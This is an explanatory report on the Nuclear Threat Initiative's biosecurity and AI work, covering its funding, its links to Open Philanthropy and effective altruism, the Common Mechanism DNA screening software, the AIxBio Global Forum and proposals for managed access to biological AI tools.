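# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's place in the AI and catastrophic risk community

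## What NTI is and why it works on AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers and, in recent years, dangers from new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). CNN founder Ted Turner and former US senator Sam Nunn set it up in 2001. NTI still devotes much of its effort to nuclear weapons. Its AI work comes mostly from its biology team, Global Biological Policy and Programs (NTI | bio), which brings AI developers, biosecurity researchers and governments together to make it harder to misuse AI in biology.

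### Founders, money and leaders

According to NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, Turner acted after watching a television report about the thousands of nuclear weapons still deployed a decade after the Cold War. He called Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, and in January 2001 the three announced the new organisation at the National Press Club. Turner promised $250 million over five years, according to LittleSis's entry on Sam Nunn, which summarises a Washington Post report. By NTI's account, its founding aim covered biological and chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones. Turner died in 2026.

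NTI is a mid-sized think tank by Washington standards, and its biology team is small. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) puts total spending for 2025 at $23.2 million. NTI | bio spent $4.8 million of that, more than any other single programme, though the two main nuclear programmes together spent $6.8 million. Individuals supplied 47% of revenue, foundations 31%, corporations 19% and governments 3%; NTI takes no money from the US government. In 2024, NTI spent $26.1 million against revenue of $19.6 million and ended the year with net assets of $76.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. NTI's annual report gives no head count. The closest indication of staff size is the pay bill in the 2024 filing, about $9.3 million, a little over a third of all expenses.

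Christine Wormuth, Secretary of the Army from 2021 to 2025, became NTI's president and chief executive on 17 November 2025, as NTI announced. She is the third person to run the organisation, after Nunn and the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz. Before her Army post she was an executive at RAND, according to GovConWire's *President Biden Taps RAND Exec Christine Wormuth for Army Secretary*. RAND is a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government and now also studies AI and biological risk.

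NTI | bio changed leaders at nearly the same time. Jaime Yassif stepped down as its vice president at the end of 2025 and then advised the team as a consultant, according to the NTI staff biography *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. Yassif had come to NTI from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still gives to NTI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Its biosecurity community, a loose network of funders, researchers and nonprofits, ranks engineered pandemics among the worst threats humanity faces.

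Jake Jordan took over NTI | bio in March 2026, according to NTI's *Jake Jordan, PhD*. He is a chemical engineer who had advised two US government agencies that fund high-risk research, one for defence and one for health. He had also worked with the team from 2018 to 2020, when he launched and led the project that produced NTI's best-known biosecurity software.

### Why AI matters to a biosecurity group

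AI affects both the nuclear and biological sides of NTI's mission. Jill Hruby co-wrote a report on AI in nuclear-weapon systems while a fellow at NTI. In 2025 NTI also spent about $850,000 on FutureSafe, a programme on AI and other new technologies that grew out of advisers' concerns, including about AI in nuclear decision-making. The rest of NTI's AI work is about biological risks.

Two kinds of AI system are relevant here. Frontier models, such as those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are among the most capable general-purpose systems. They answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on their own. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to design a protein or predict what it does. Researchers want both for purposes such as developing vaccines faster, but both are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial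 or harmful ends. Synthetic DNA is also dual use. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as fundamental to American biotechnology but open to accidental or deliberate misuse.

NTI worries most about global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to populations worldwide. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, it presented senior officials and technologists with a fictional scenario in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that sickens 850 million people and kills 60 million. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran's report on the discussion, concludes that AI is making it easier for malicious people to develop biological weapons and increasing the maximum harm such weapons could do.

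The lower barrier is mainly a worry about frontier models. Causing an outbreak deliberately now takes a good deal of training and practical skill, and a patient, knowledgeable assistant might supply some of what an amateur lacks. The higher ceiling is mainly a worry about biological AI tools, which might help an expert design something worse than what occurs in nature. The two worries overlap, since a frontier model that works as an agent can run specialised software for a user who couldn't run it alone. The distinction still matters in practice because a company that runs a frontier model on its own servers can refuse requests and watch for abuse, while many biological AI tools are free to download. NTI estimates that fewer than 3% of them have any safeguards against misuse.

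None of this shows how large the danger is. A tabletop exercise assumes the catastrophe from the start. The participants in Munich were giving an informed opinion when they called such misuse a plausible near-term risk, and researchers who try to measure AI's effect disagree about it.

### How NTI usually works

NTI, which has no regulatory power, usually gathers experts, helps them build a tool or agree on a norm, and then passes the result to a body that can keep it going. Its largest nuclear success, by its own account, followed a similar route. NTI prompted the US government to create a programme that has since spent more than $3 billion removing or eliminating over 200 bombs' worth of nuclear material from dozens of countries.

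In biology the pattern goes back to 2004, when NTI paid for a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* named seven categories of "experiments of concern" that deserved careful review before anyone began them. Writing for NTI in September 2026, Jordan said that this framework informed US oversight of dual-use research, and that federal policies still consider its central question of what a project's results could make possible, good and bad. "Informed" is a modest claim, and NTI only funded the work, but if Jordan is even half right, the grant was very productive.

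Governments had done so little that a private group had room to act. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science* cites a finding from the Global Health Security Index, also an NTI project, that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research. In 2018 Jordan launched the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, which spread the work among companies, funders, publishers and scientists. One result was a compact under which research funders agree to weigh biosecurity risks before they award money. Another was the Common Mechanism, free software that DNA companies use to check their orders. The Common Mechanism illustrates NTI's whole method, including the part that has gone less well.

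### The Common Mechanism, from proposal to handover

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In DNA synthesis screening, the company first checks what the customer ordered and who the customer is. AI has made this old safeguard more interesting because AI models produce information, which somebody still has to turn into physical material. A check at that point can work regardless of which model gave the advice.

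When the 2018 initiative began, screening of DNA orders was voluntary and patchy. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, did screen, and they held about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, according to NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*. Most countries did not require other companies to screen. As DNA got cheaper, the staff time spent reviewing suspicious orders also took up a growing share of the screening companies' costs.

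Better software existed, but a company in Shanghai or Bangalore would not readily have adopted much of it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the US government had paid for screening tools through programmes closely tied to defence and intelligence. Export controls restricted access to them, and foreign users had little reason to trust tools they could not inspect. In 2020 a working group that NTI ran with the World Economic Forum proposed an open tool instead, with an international organisation to look after it. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America guided the design until 2023.

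The software makes three checks, according to Wheeler and colleagues. It compares an order with a database of sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, drawn from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. It looks for the known organism that the order most resembles and checks whether that organism is on an official control list. Then it clears genes with harmless everyday functions, since even a dangerous microbe has plenty of them and each false alarm takes time to review. A flag prompts someone at the company to look more closely, and many flagged orders will turn out to be legitimate research. The company can run the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its customers' designs, which are often trade secrets, to anyone else.

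In February 2024, NTI launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body based in Geneva with Piers Millett as its first director. NTI handed the Common Mechanism software over to IBBIS, which has distributed and developed it since then. NTI (2024) reported that it had secured donor funding for IBBIS's initial running costs.

Scientists showed that generative AI can redesign harmful proteins into variants that screening software misses. Several groups then patched the software together. According to Jordan, the patched software caught an average of 72% of the variants, and 97% of those most likely to still work. In July 2026, IBBIS released a second version of the Common Mechanism that runs about a hundred times faster. Its *Continued development of Commec* (the software's short name) reports that the new version catches more than 97%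 of AI-redesigned proteins. That figure comes from an appeal for funds, so it is the developer's own best case.

IBBIS lists users of the Common Mechanism in the United States, the European Union and China, including the large DNA maker Dynegene. It also says that safety teams inside frontier AI companies have used the software for testing because its code and databases are fully open. Peresson (2025), in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, adds CATALOG, a firm that encodes data in DNA, to the list of users. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank not involved in the project, credits low-cost tools with helping screening spread and names the Common Mechanism as one of the free ones.

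Nobody has published a count of the companies that run it, or an estimate of how many would not be screening without it. The number that circulates in the field is a target from *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* by Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The 80% figure from 2018, by contrast, was a share of manufacturing capacity. The difference matters because a few big firms can account for most of the capacity, while someone with bad intentions needs only one small firm that doesn't screen. Monrad and colleagues also say that technical advances, including AI agents, could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and that they would shift their effort elsewhere if that happened.

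Government policy may do more than free software to spread DNA screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who takes federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must use screening software that NIST has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes it but objects that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and asks Congress for a law that applies to every supplier.

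Such a law would also benefit firms that already screen, because competitors could no longer undercut them by skipping the expense. Emily Leproust, an NTI board member and donor, runs Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA. The argument for the law doesn't depend on her, but she does have an interest in it. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the problems that screening policy must address. Hopkins works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre on epidemics and biosecurity and one of NTI's partners on AI. She expects the rules to reach well beyond the United States, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

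The Common Mechanism may not be in good shape by then. IBBIS supported the software out of its founding grant and has never received money specifically for it. In its 2026 appeal, IBBIS warned that without new funds the project would go into maintenance mode in November, just as the American policy arrived. Tessa Alexanian, who had led the work since 2024, left that month for Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity nonprofit where Monrad works. IBBIS asked for at least $206,000, which would keep one full-time developer for a year and is less than a twentieth of what NTI | bio spent in 2025.

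## Open Philanthropy's grants and the effective altruism connection

Between 2017 and 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded NTI eight grants totaling $29.5 million for work on biological risks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017, Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* described the couple as top new funders in biosecurity.

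| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | Planning the Global Health Security Index |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 over three years | Biosecurity programme |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 over two years | Building the Index |
| November 2018 | $1,904,942 over three years | Projects on global catastrophic biological risks |
| February 2020 | $8,000,000 over three years | Biosecurity programme |
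| May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work |
| December 2021 | $1,250,000 over two years | Reducing global catastrophic biological risks |
| 2023 | $7,831,500 over three years | The same, including gene synthesis, the ban on biological weapons and building the field |

### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* explains why the funder made its $6 million grant in October 2017. Open Philanthropy admired NTI's record in nuclear security and its ability to make progress with foreign governments. It also had confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, a former White House biodefence official who had joined NTI that March to run the biology programme. About $2.1 million would pay for staff, $2.65 million for projects and $750,000 for ideas that arose later. Open Philanthropy's main doubt was whether NTI could hire fast enough to carry out its plans.

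Those plans included biosecurity work in China and new norms for dual-use research. The China work has continued, and NTI says that in 2025 its biology team took an American delegation there for the first in-person nongovernmental dialogue since 2018. The two sides jointly called for measures including mandatory DNA synthesis screening.

The Global Health Security Index was a broader project, in which NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit would score at least 194 countries from public information and embarrass those with low scores into spending more. The World Health Organization already evaluated countries, but Open Philanthropy thought that a country could score well on its system while being unprepared for a pandemic. The Index's first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States first. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans,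 so the Index seems to have had much the same flaw as the WHO's system.

### How much NTI depends on it

NTI as a whole could manage without Open Philanthropy. It spent about $191 million from 2017 to 2025, according to tax filings on ProPublica and NTI's own figure for 2025. The eight grants equal about 15% of that. NTI | bio depends on the funding far more. Spread evenly over three years, the 2023 grant comes to $2.6 million a year, a little over half of what the team spent in 2025.

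That grant should run out in 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears on NTI's list of donors for 2025, but the list gives no amounts, and the money may be an instalment of the 2023 grant. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a newer award to NTI.

Other donors have paid for parts of the biology work. NTI's announcement of the Index named the Robertson Foundation as a co-funder, and the Gates Foundation had supported NTI earlier. Sentinel Bio backed a later paper on managed access to biological AI tools. The largest sum in recent tax filings, as compiled by Grantable, is $21 million from the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation between 2020 and 2022. That is more than Open Philanthropy awarded from 2020 onwards, though it is unclear how much of it reached the biology team. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is second, with $14.3 million. It passes on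 other donors' money, so its total may include some of Open Philanthropy's grants.

### Jaime Yassif's move from funder to grantee

Yassif was Open Philanthropy's first programme officer for biosecurity. She investigated the $6 million grant of October 2017 and, according to Open Philanthropy, the $3.6 million Index grant of July 2018. In November 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded NTI another $1.9 million for work on catastrophic risks. NTI announced that Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry out the projects funded by this grant, which included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons. She joined in 2019 and by 2022 was the vice president in charge of NTI | bio.

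As an Open Philanthropy grant officer, Yassif recommended more than $9 million for NTI, then went to work there on projects that Open Philanthropy was funding. Claire Zabel, another programme officer, investigated the November 2018 grant, according to Open Philanthropy. That looks like a sensible but limited precaution, because Zabel was presumably judging work that a colleague was about to take on. The published accounts don't include the date when Yassif and NTI first discussed the job, so outsiders can't tell whether those talks overlapped with the July grant.

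An innocent explanation probably accounts for most of this. Few people knew this subject in 2018. Yassif had already worked on it at the US Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services, and NTI would have had reason to want her regardless of her last employer. Open Philanthropy also kept giving after she left, and it names Andrew Snyder-Beattie as the investigator of the largest of the eight grants, $8 million in February 2020.

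It is harder to judge whether the money changed NTI | bio's priorities. In 2017 Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus on global catastrophes, and predicted only "a moderate level of engagement" with the idea. Five years later, the person who had run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants was running NTI's biology team. The stated purposes of the grants also narrowed. The early ones covered general biosecurity and the preparedness of every country, while Open Philanthropy described the 2021 and 2023 grants as support for reducing global catastrophic biological risks.

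That pattern could mean that Open Philanthropy gradually drew NTI towards its own priorities. It could also mean that NTI hired someone who already held those priorities, or that Open Philanthropy left ordinary preparedness to others once COVID-19 had made it popular. The grants alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

People move between NTI | bio and the US government at least as often. Cameron had returned to the White House by March 2021. Andrew Hebbeler, who had been planning an exercise with Yassif, left for the White House science office the same year. Jordan had advised federal agencies before joining. Any concern that NTI | bio adopts the outlook of the people around it therefore applies to the government's outlook too.

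### How effective altruists see NTI

Effective altruists mostly treat NTI as a capable ally. Open Philanthropy called it one of the most effective nongovernmental organisations working against weapons of mass destruction. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, is on NTI's 2025 donor list. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known career adviser, calls these risks plausibly one of the most important challenges facing humankind and argues that existing work often overlooks them. For a reader who accepts that, NTI | bio is an obvious place to apply for a job.

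NTI began separately from the effective altruism movement. Nunn and Turner founded it about a decade before anyone used the term, and they started from nuclear weapons rather than a general search for the best use of a donation. NTI also has a different audience. It talks to governments, diplomats, former generals and, increasingly, film-makers. In 2025 it spent $4.1 million on communications and public education, nearly as much as its biology budget, and advised Kathryn Bigelow on a film about a nuclear missile launched at the United States.

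The priorities of Open Philanthropy and NTI overlap only in part. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel (2018) told an effective altruism conference that her work concerned risks that could derail or destroy civilisation, because the aim was to protect the long-term future. She suggested that effective altruists look for measures useful only in the very worst emergencies, since people dealing with everyday disease had little reason to develop them. NTI also works on catastrophes, but some of its activities are easy to justify without any view about the far future. It trains young biosecurity professionals, and during COVID-19 it received money to help local officials and poorer countries, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (May 2020)*.

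### Lentzos's criticism of the funding

Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological arms control, made the best-known case against Open Philanthropy's role in a 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She criticized the funder's effect on the whole field, which included NTI.

She began with how quickly a single private funder had become powerful in international biosecurity policy. It gave large sums to a few organisations, whose influence grew as a result. NTI was not the biggest recipient. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) records a grant of $20.2 million over three years, two and a half times the largest that NTI received.

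Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, careless research and deliberate attacks by states or terrorists. Lentzos argued that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these events, yet the new money was pulling much of the field's experienced research capacity towards them. Heavy investment in one area "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking", including the questions researchers ask and the policies they propose. She also argued that a foundation answers to its donors rather than to citizens, as governments do at least in theory, and that Open Philanthropy had gained its influence faster than academics could examine its work.

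Lentzos had worried about rich donors' attention before. Bill Gates warned of bioterrorism at a security summit in Munich in February 2017. In *Ignore Bill Gates*, Lentzos (2017) objected to the renewed focus on terrorists, whom she considers less dangerous than states. Her view rests partly on a technical argument that biological weapons are hard to make.

One answer to her is that the money was new. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, its first look at the field, found that philanthropists were doing little, while the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012. A few million dollars a year for NTI took nothing away from vaccines or hospitals. This answers her well on money but less well on people, because an experienced researcher who switches to catastrophic risks stops doing other work, and a replacement takes years to train. Open Philanthropy tried to add people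 through a scheme for early-career researchers, but had accepted only six by mid-2018.

Another answer is that a low probability can matter if the harm is big enough. To use invented numbers, an event that would kill 100 million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year would kill 100,000 people a year on average, which would justify a lot of spending. If the chance is one in a million, the average falls to 100. The logic is sound, but nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, and Lentzos's objection is partly that the people best placed to find out now depend on a funder that has already reached a conclusion. Effective altruists who also count the lives of future generations will reach the larger figure more easily, but Lentzos need not accept that way of counting.

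Her point about accountability can also be used to support foundations. Elected governments answer to voters, who tend to care about the next few years and their own country, so governments neglect problems like a pandemic that might come in 2050 and start somewhere else. A foundation can be more patient. That is a reason to want foundations in the field, but it doesn't show that one of them should be so much larger than the rest.

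NTI's own publicity supports Lentzos on the extent of Open Philanthropy's influence. *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* credits Yassif with $40 million in grants at Open Philanthropy "which rebuilt the field". About a quarter of that sum went to NTI. NTI meant this as praise, but Lentzos was describing just such a field, one that a single grant officer could rebuild in a few years. A year before the article appeared, Zabel had called similar doubts among biosecurity experts "very reasonable", and was uneasy that people might read the funder's money as a strong endorsement of particular career paths. Lentzos goes too far, at least for NTI, in suggesting that the money served only a narrow concern. Roughly 15% of what NTI received paid for the Index and COVID-19 work, and nearly half supported the biosecurity programme in general.

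### Influence in Washington

Reporters began to examine the funder's influence once AI became a political subject. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered DNA synthesis screening among many other things. The stories were mainly about RAND and the fellows, but they matter to NTI because RAND and Johns Hopkins are now its partners on AI and biology, and all three have taken money from Open Philanthropy. Their agreement about a risk is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their funders were unrelated, although a shared funder does not make them wrong.

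The funding has continued. Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support (2025)* (2026) lists a $4.6 million grant in January 2025 to a commission that advises American policymakers on biological threats. AI is now a large part of the funder's case for such work. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* invited applications until May 2026 for projects to prevent engineered threats or improve the response to them. One reason it gave was that AI could lower the barriers to biological weapons.

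NTI has its own connections in Congress. It registered to lobby from April 2025, according to its *Lobbying Registration*, and spent about $580,000 that year on a new government relations programme led by former senior congressional staff. Late in 2025 it co-hosted an event on AI and biosecurity with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and an honorary director of NTI. Such connections go back to Nunn's years in the Senate and owe little to effective altruism.

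### The monkeypox exercise and a false accusation

In 2022 people on social media accused NTI of something much worse than taking a rich donor's money. The accusation concerned an online exercise that NTI and the Munich Security Conference held on 17 March 2021 for 19 senior leaders and experts, including the head of China's disease control centre and the World Health Organization's emergencies chief. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario, in which terrorists release an engineered strain of monkeypox in a fictional country called Brinia on 15 May 2022. The first signs are 1,421 cases and four deaths, and by December 2023 about 271 million people have died.

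In May 2022, real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries where the disease was unusual. The dates nearly matched those in the exercise, and some people took the exercise as proof that somebody had planned the outbreak. Open Philanthropy had paid for the exercise, as Yassif and colleagues acknowledge in the report's opening pages.

NTI said in a public statement that the timing was "purely a coincidence". Its expert advisers had suggested several pathogens, and NTI picked monkeypox partly because it differs from the COVID-19 virus and would make participants think about new problems. An outbreak was also plausible, because Nigeria had been dealing with one since 2017, and Britain and the United States had both found cases in 2021. The strain in the real outbreak had historically killed at most 1% of those infected, and NTI knew of no compelling evidence that anyone had engineered it.

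The only evidence for the accusation is a date. NTI announced the exercise when it took place and published the whole scenario six months before the outbreak, which a conspirator would be unlikely to do.

A fairer complaint about the exercise, and one closer to what Lentzos had in mind, is that the recommendations came from Yassif and colleagues, who wrote them afterwards and did not ask the participants to endorse them. One recommendation was to create an international body to reduce the risks of new biotechnology. NTI was already working to set up such a body, which became IBBIS.

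## The AIxBio Global Forum: work with Johns Hopkins, RAND and AI developers

NTI does most of its joint work on AI and biology through the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group it set up in 2024. AIxBio is shorthand for the use of AI in the life sciences. The Forum has no legal powers, so its advice matters only when a government, company or funder acts on it.

### How the Forum began

The idea for the forum came from an October 2023 NTI report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. The experts disagreed about how much risk AI added and which tools were most dangerous, but broadly agreed that AI would let more people engineer biology. The report's first recommendation was an international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers and biosecurity experts could work out safeguards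 together. Staff at Google DeepMind commented on the draft.

NTI reported that more than 25 people attended the first meeting, held online on 10 and 11 April 2024. Some came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, others from multilateral institutions and from countries including China, India and Nigeria. Participants wanted to include countries that have no advanced AI of their own, and one said that AI's benefits will take investment but "the risks will come for free".

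That autumn NTI started two working groups. More than 50 experts in total attended their first sessions, according to NTI. One group works on safeguards for biological AI tools, and the other tracks new capabilities and studies how to assess their risks.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names 19 of the Forum's more than 25 members, those who wanted to publicise their role. They include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Sella Nevo of RAND, Piers Millett of IBBIS (the body NTI founded to run its DNA screening software), Claire Qureshi of the funder Sentinel Bio, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Others work in Nigeria, Jordan, India and Singapore. None of the 19 works for Anthropic, OpenAI or Johns Hopkins, though some of the unnamed members might.

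The Forum regularly publishes a "horizon scan", a summary of new AI tools for biology with a forecast of what may come next. The spring 2026 edition found steady, incremental progress in protein design, and coding agents that make computational biology easier for newcomers. The working groups have also produced technical proposals. The most developed is a plan for controlling who can use risky biological AI tools.

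### The July 2025 statement

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) repeats NTI's worries that AI could make attacks easier and more harmful, and adds that it could weaken existing defences, including DNA screening and systems for spotting outbreaks. The signatories think that, without sufficient safeguards, misusing AI to design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could become feasible "within the next few years", though they call the timeline uncertain and give no probability.

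The signatories' request is vague. They want governments, industry, academics and philanthropists to develop rules and technical safeguards together. NTI's own *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* is more specific, recommending that governments spread good safeguards through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. The statement was probably easier to sign without that recommendation.

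The 40 published signatories include Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Anjali Gopal of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; the geneticist George Church; and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. All signed as individuals, so Gopal's signature does not commit Anthropic. No signatory lists RAND, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as an employer, although Nevo and Griffin belong to the Forum.

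Six of the signatories have co-written NTI reports on AI and biology, and a seventh, Elizabeth Cameron, used to run NTI's biology team. The more than 30 others include scientists at Stanford, Princeton and Tsinghua, so the concern clearly extends well beyond NTI. The list is weaker evidence that the danger is as close as the signatories think, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

### Johns Hopkins

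The best-known joint project of NTI and Johns Hopkins is the Global Health Security Index. After COVID-19, critics took the American death toll as proof that the Index, which had ranked the United States first, measured the wrong things. Its authors replied that it measured a country's capacity and could not predict whether leaders would use it. They added that the United States had lost points for access to health care and public confidence in government. This is a fair defence of the individual scores but a weaker one of the overall ranking, which was the part designed to attract attention.

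Their clearest joint effort on AI is a submission to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology and defence. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote the submission, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, on behalf of NTI | bio, the Johns Hopkins centre, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Hopkins was the contact for the document, and Johns Hopkins seems to have led the drafting.

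The four groups asked the commission to concentrate on AI that could help someone bring back an extinct virus or create a new one able to start a pandemic. They wanted mandatory tests for such abilities before companies released highly capable models, and they wanted every DNA maker to screen customers and orders, regardless of who funded the research. They argued that this narrow focus would leave the vast majority of AI work in biology unobstructed.

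Johns Hopkins had separately arrived at the idea of a forum. In November 2023 its staff met leading AI companies and US officials, and concluded that government and industry needed a place to share information about biological risks and test results. The joint submission, dated 9 April 2024, backed a consortium for that purpose, led by a government agency. NTI's Forum first met the next day.

The two organisations now divide the work roughly by audience. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* lists many comments to US agencies, testimony in December 2025 and academic papers on which AI capabilities matter most. NTI spends more of its effort on diplomats and foreign scientists. Their work overlaps in Washington, where both advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan in 2025.

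### RAND

NTI and RAND held an official side event at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, chaired by Yassif and Nevo. About 25 experts took part, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. Many favoured "if-then" rules, in which developers and governments agree beforehand what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. NTI reported that experts from government AI safety institutes said outside groups could help them plan research.

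RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological AI tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should get case-by-case review. Eight of the 13 red tools are fully open source. RAND is now building a public website to keep the ratings current, but only trusted governments will see the more detailed assessments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools.

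NTI has relied on this work. Its plan for controlling access uses misuse scenarios adapted from RAND's index, and four RAND researchers contributed to the project. But NTI also intends to define its own risk tiers, so a developer might soon get a colour rating from RAND and a numbered tier from NTI for the same tool. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) also gives RAND's own list of remedies. Some duplication is reasonable while nobody knows the best way to rate these tools, but a small university laboratory would still be better off with one scale.

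### AI developers

AI companies mainly give the Forum their time and technical knowledge, and there is little sign that they fund it. In its main AI reports, NTI thanks philanthropies: Fidelity Charitable for the 2023 report, Sentinel Bio for the access plan and Open Philanthropy for the Munich exercise that O'Prey and Teran described. Fidelity Charitable passes on gifts from private donors, so readers can't tell from the acknowledgment who gave the money. NTI also takes money from corporations, but it is unclear whether any of them are AI developers.

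NTI asks developers to think about misuse while designing a tool, to limit access in proportion to the risk, and to share what they learn. Some large companies already did much of this. For example, anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, on the company's servers, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download it.

Google also makes its most important safety decisions itself. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes more than 15 partnerships formed in a year and early access to new systems for trusted researchers, but does not mention NTI. Helen King, who oversees responsibility at Google DeepMind, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without appropriate protections. She added that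 no model had reached that level, according to Google's own tests.

DeepMind and NTI have also both been working on how a DNA maker can tell where a design came from. NTI and the software firm Lattice Automation built a prototype that records how someone generated or changed a sequence, signs the record cryptographically and sends it with the sequence, as NTI explains. In September 2026, *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) announced DeepMind's alternative, a watermark within the design itself. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that leaves the protein's function intact. The methods could complement each other, since an attached record can hold more detail than a watermark but is easier to lose. Both depend on toolmakers choosing to use them.

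### How managed access would work

Managed access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them a tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk, based on how much a tool could help with misuse. A tool's level rises if its developers trained it on new laboratory data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

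Carter and Butchello also recommend lighter checks for people who use a model through an application programming interface (API) than for those who download it. Someone who downloads a whole model can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. An API user only sends requests to the developer's computers, so the developer keeps control of the model.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
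|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

One of their examples at level 3 is a model that designs new versions of a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy. A university researcher could use it through an API after the developer checked an institutional email address. To download it, the researcher might also have to show identification or join a video call, point to published work, and sign a licence that forbids sharing. Most tools would probably fall into the lower levels, with few or no checks.

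### Objections to managed access

Many biologists object that restrictions clash with open science. Journals and funders often require researchers to publish their code and data so that others can check the results. Career incentives also favor open release, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees. It took years to persuade such committees to value open software, and most would give little credit for a restricted release. Someone must also keep paying to host a restricted tool long after the grant ends.

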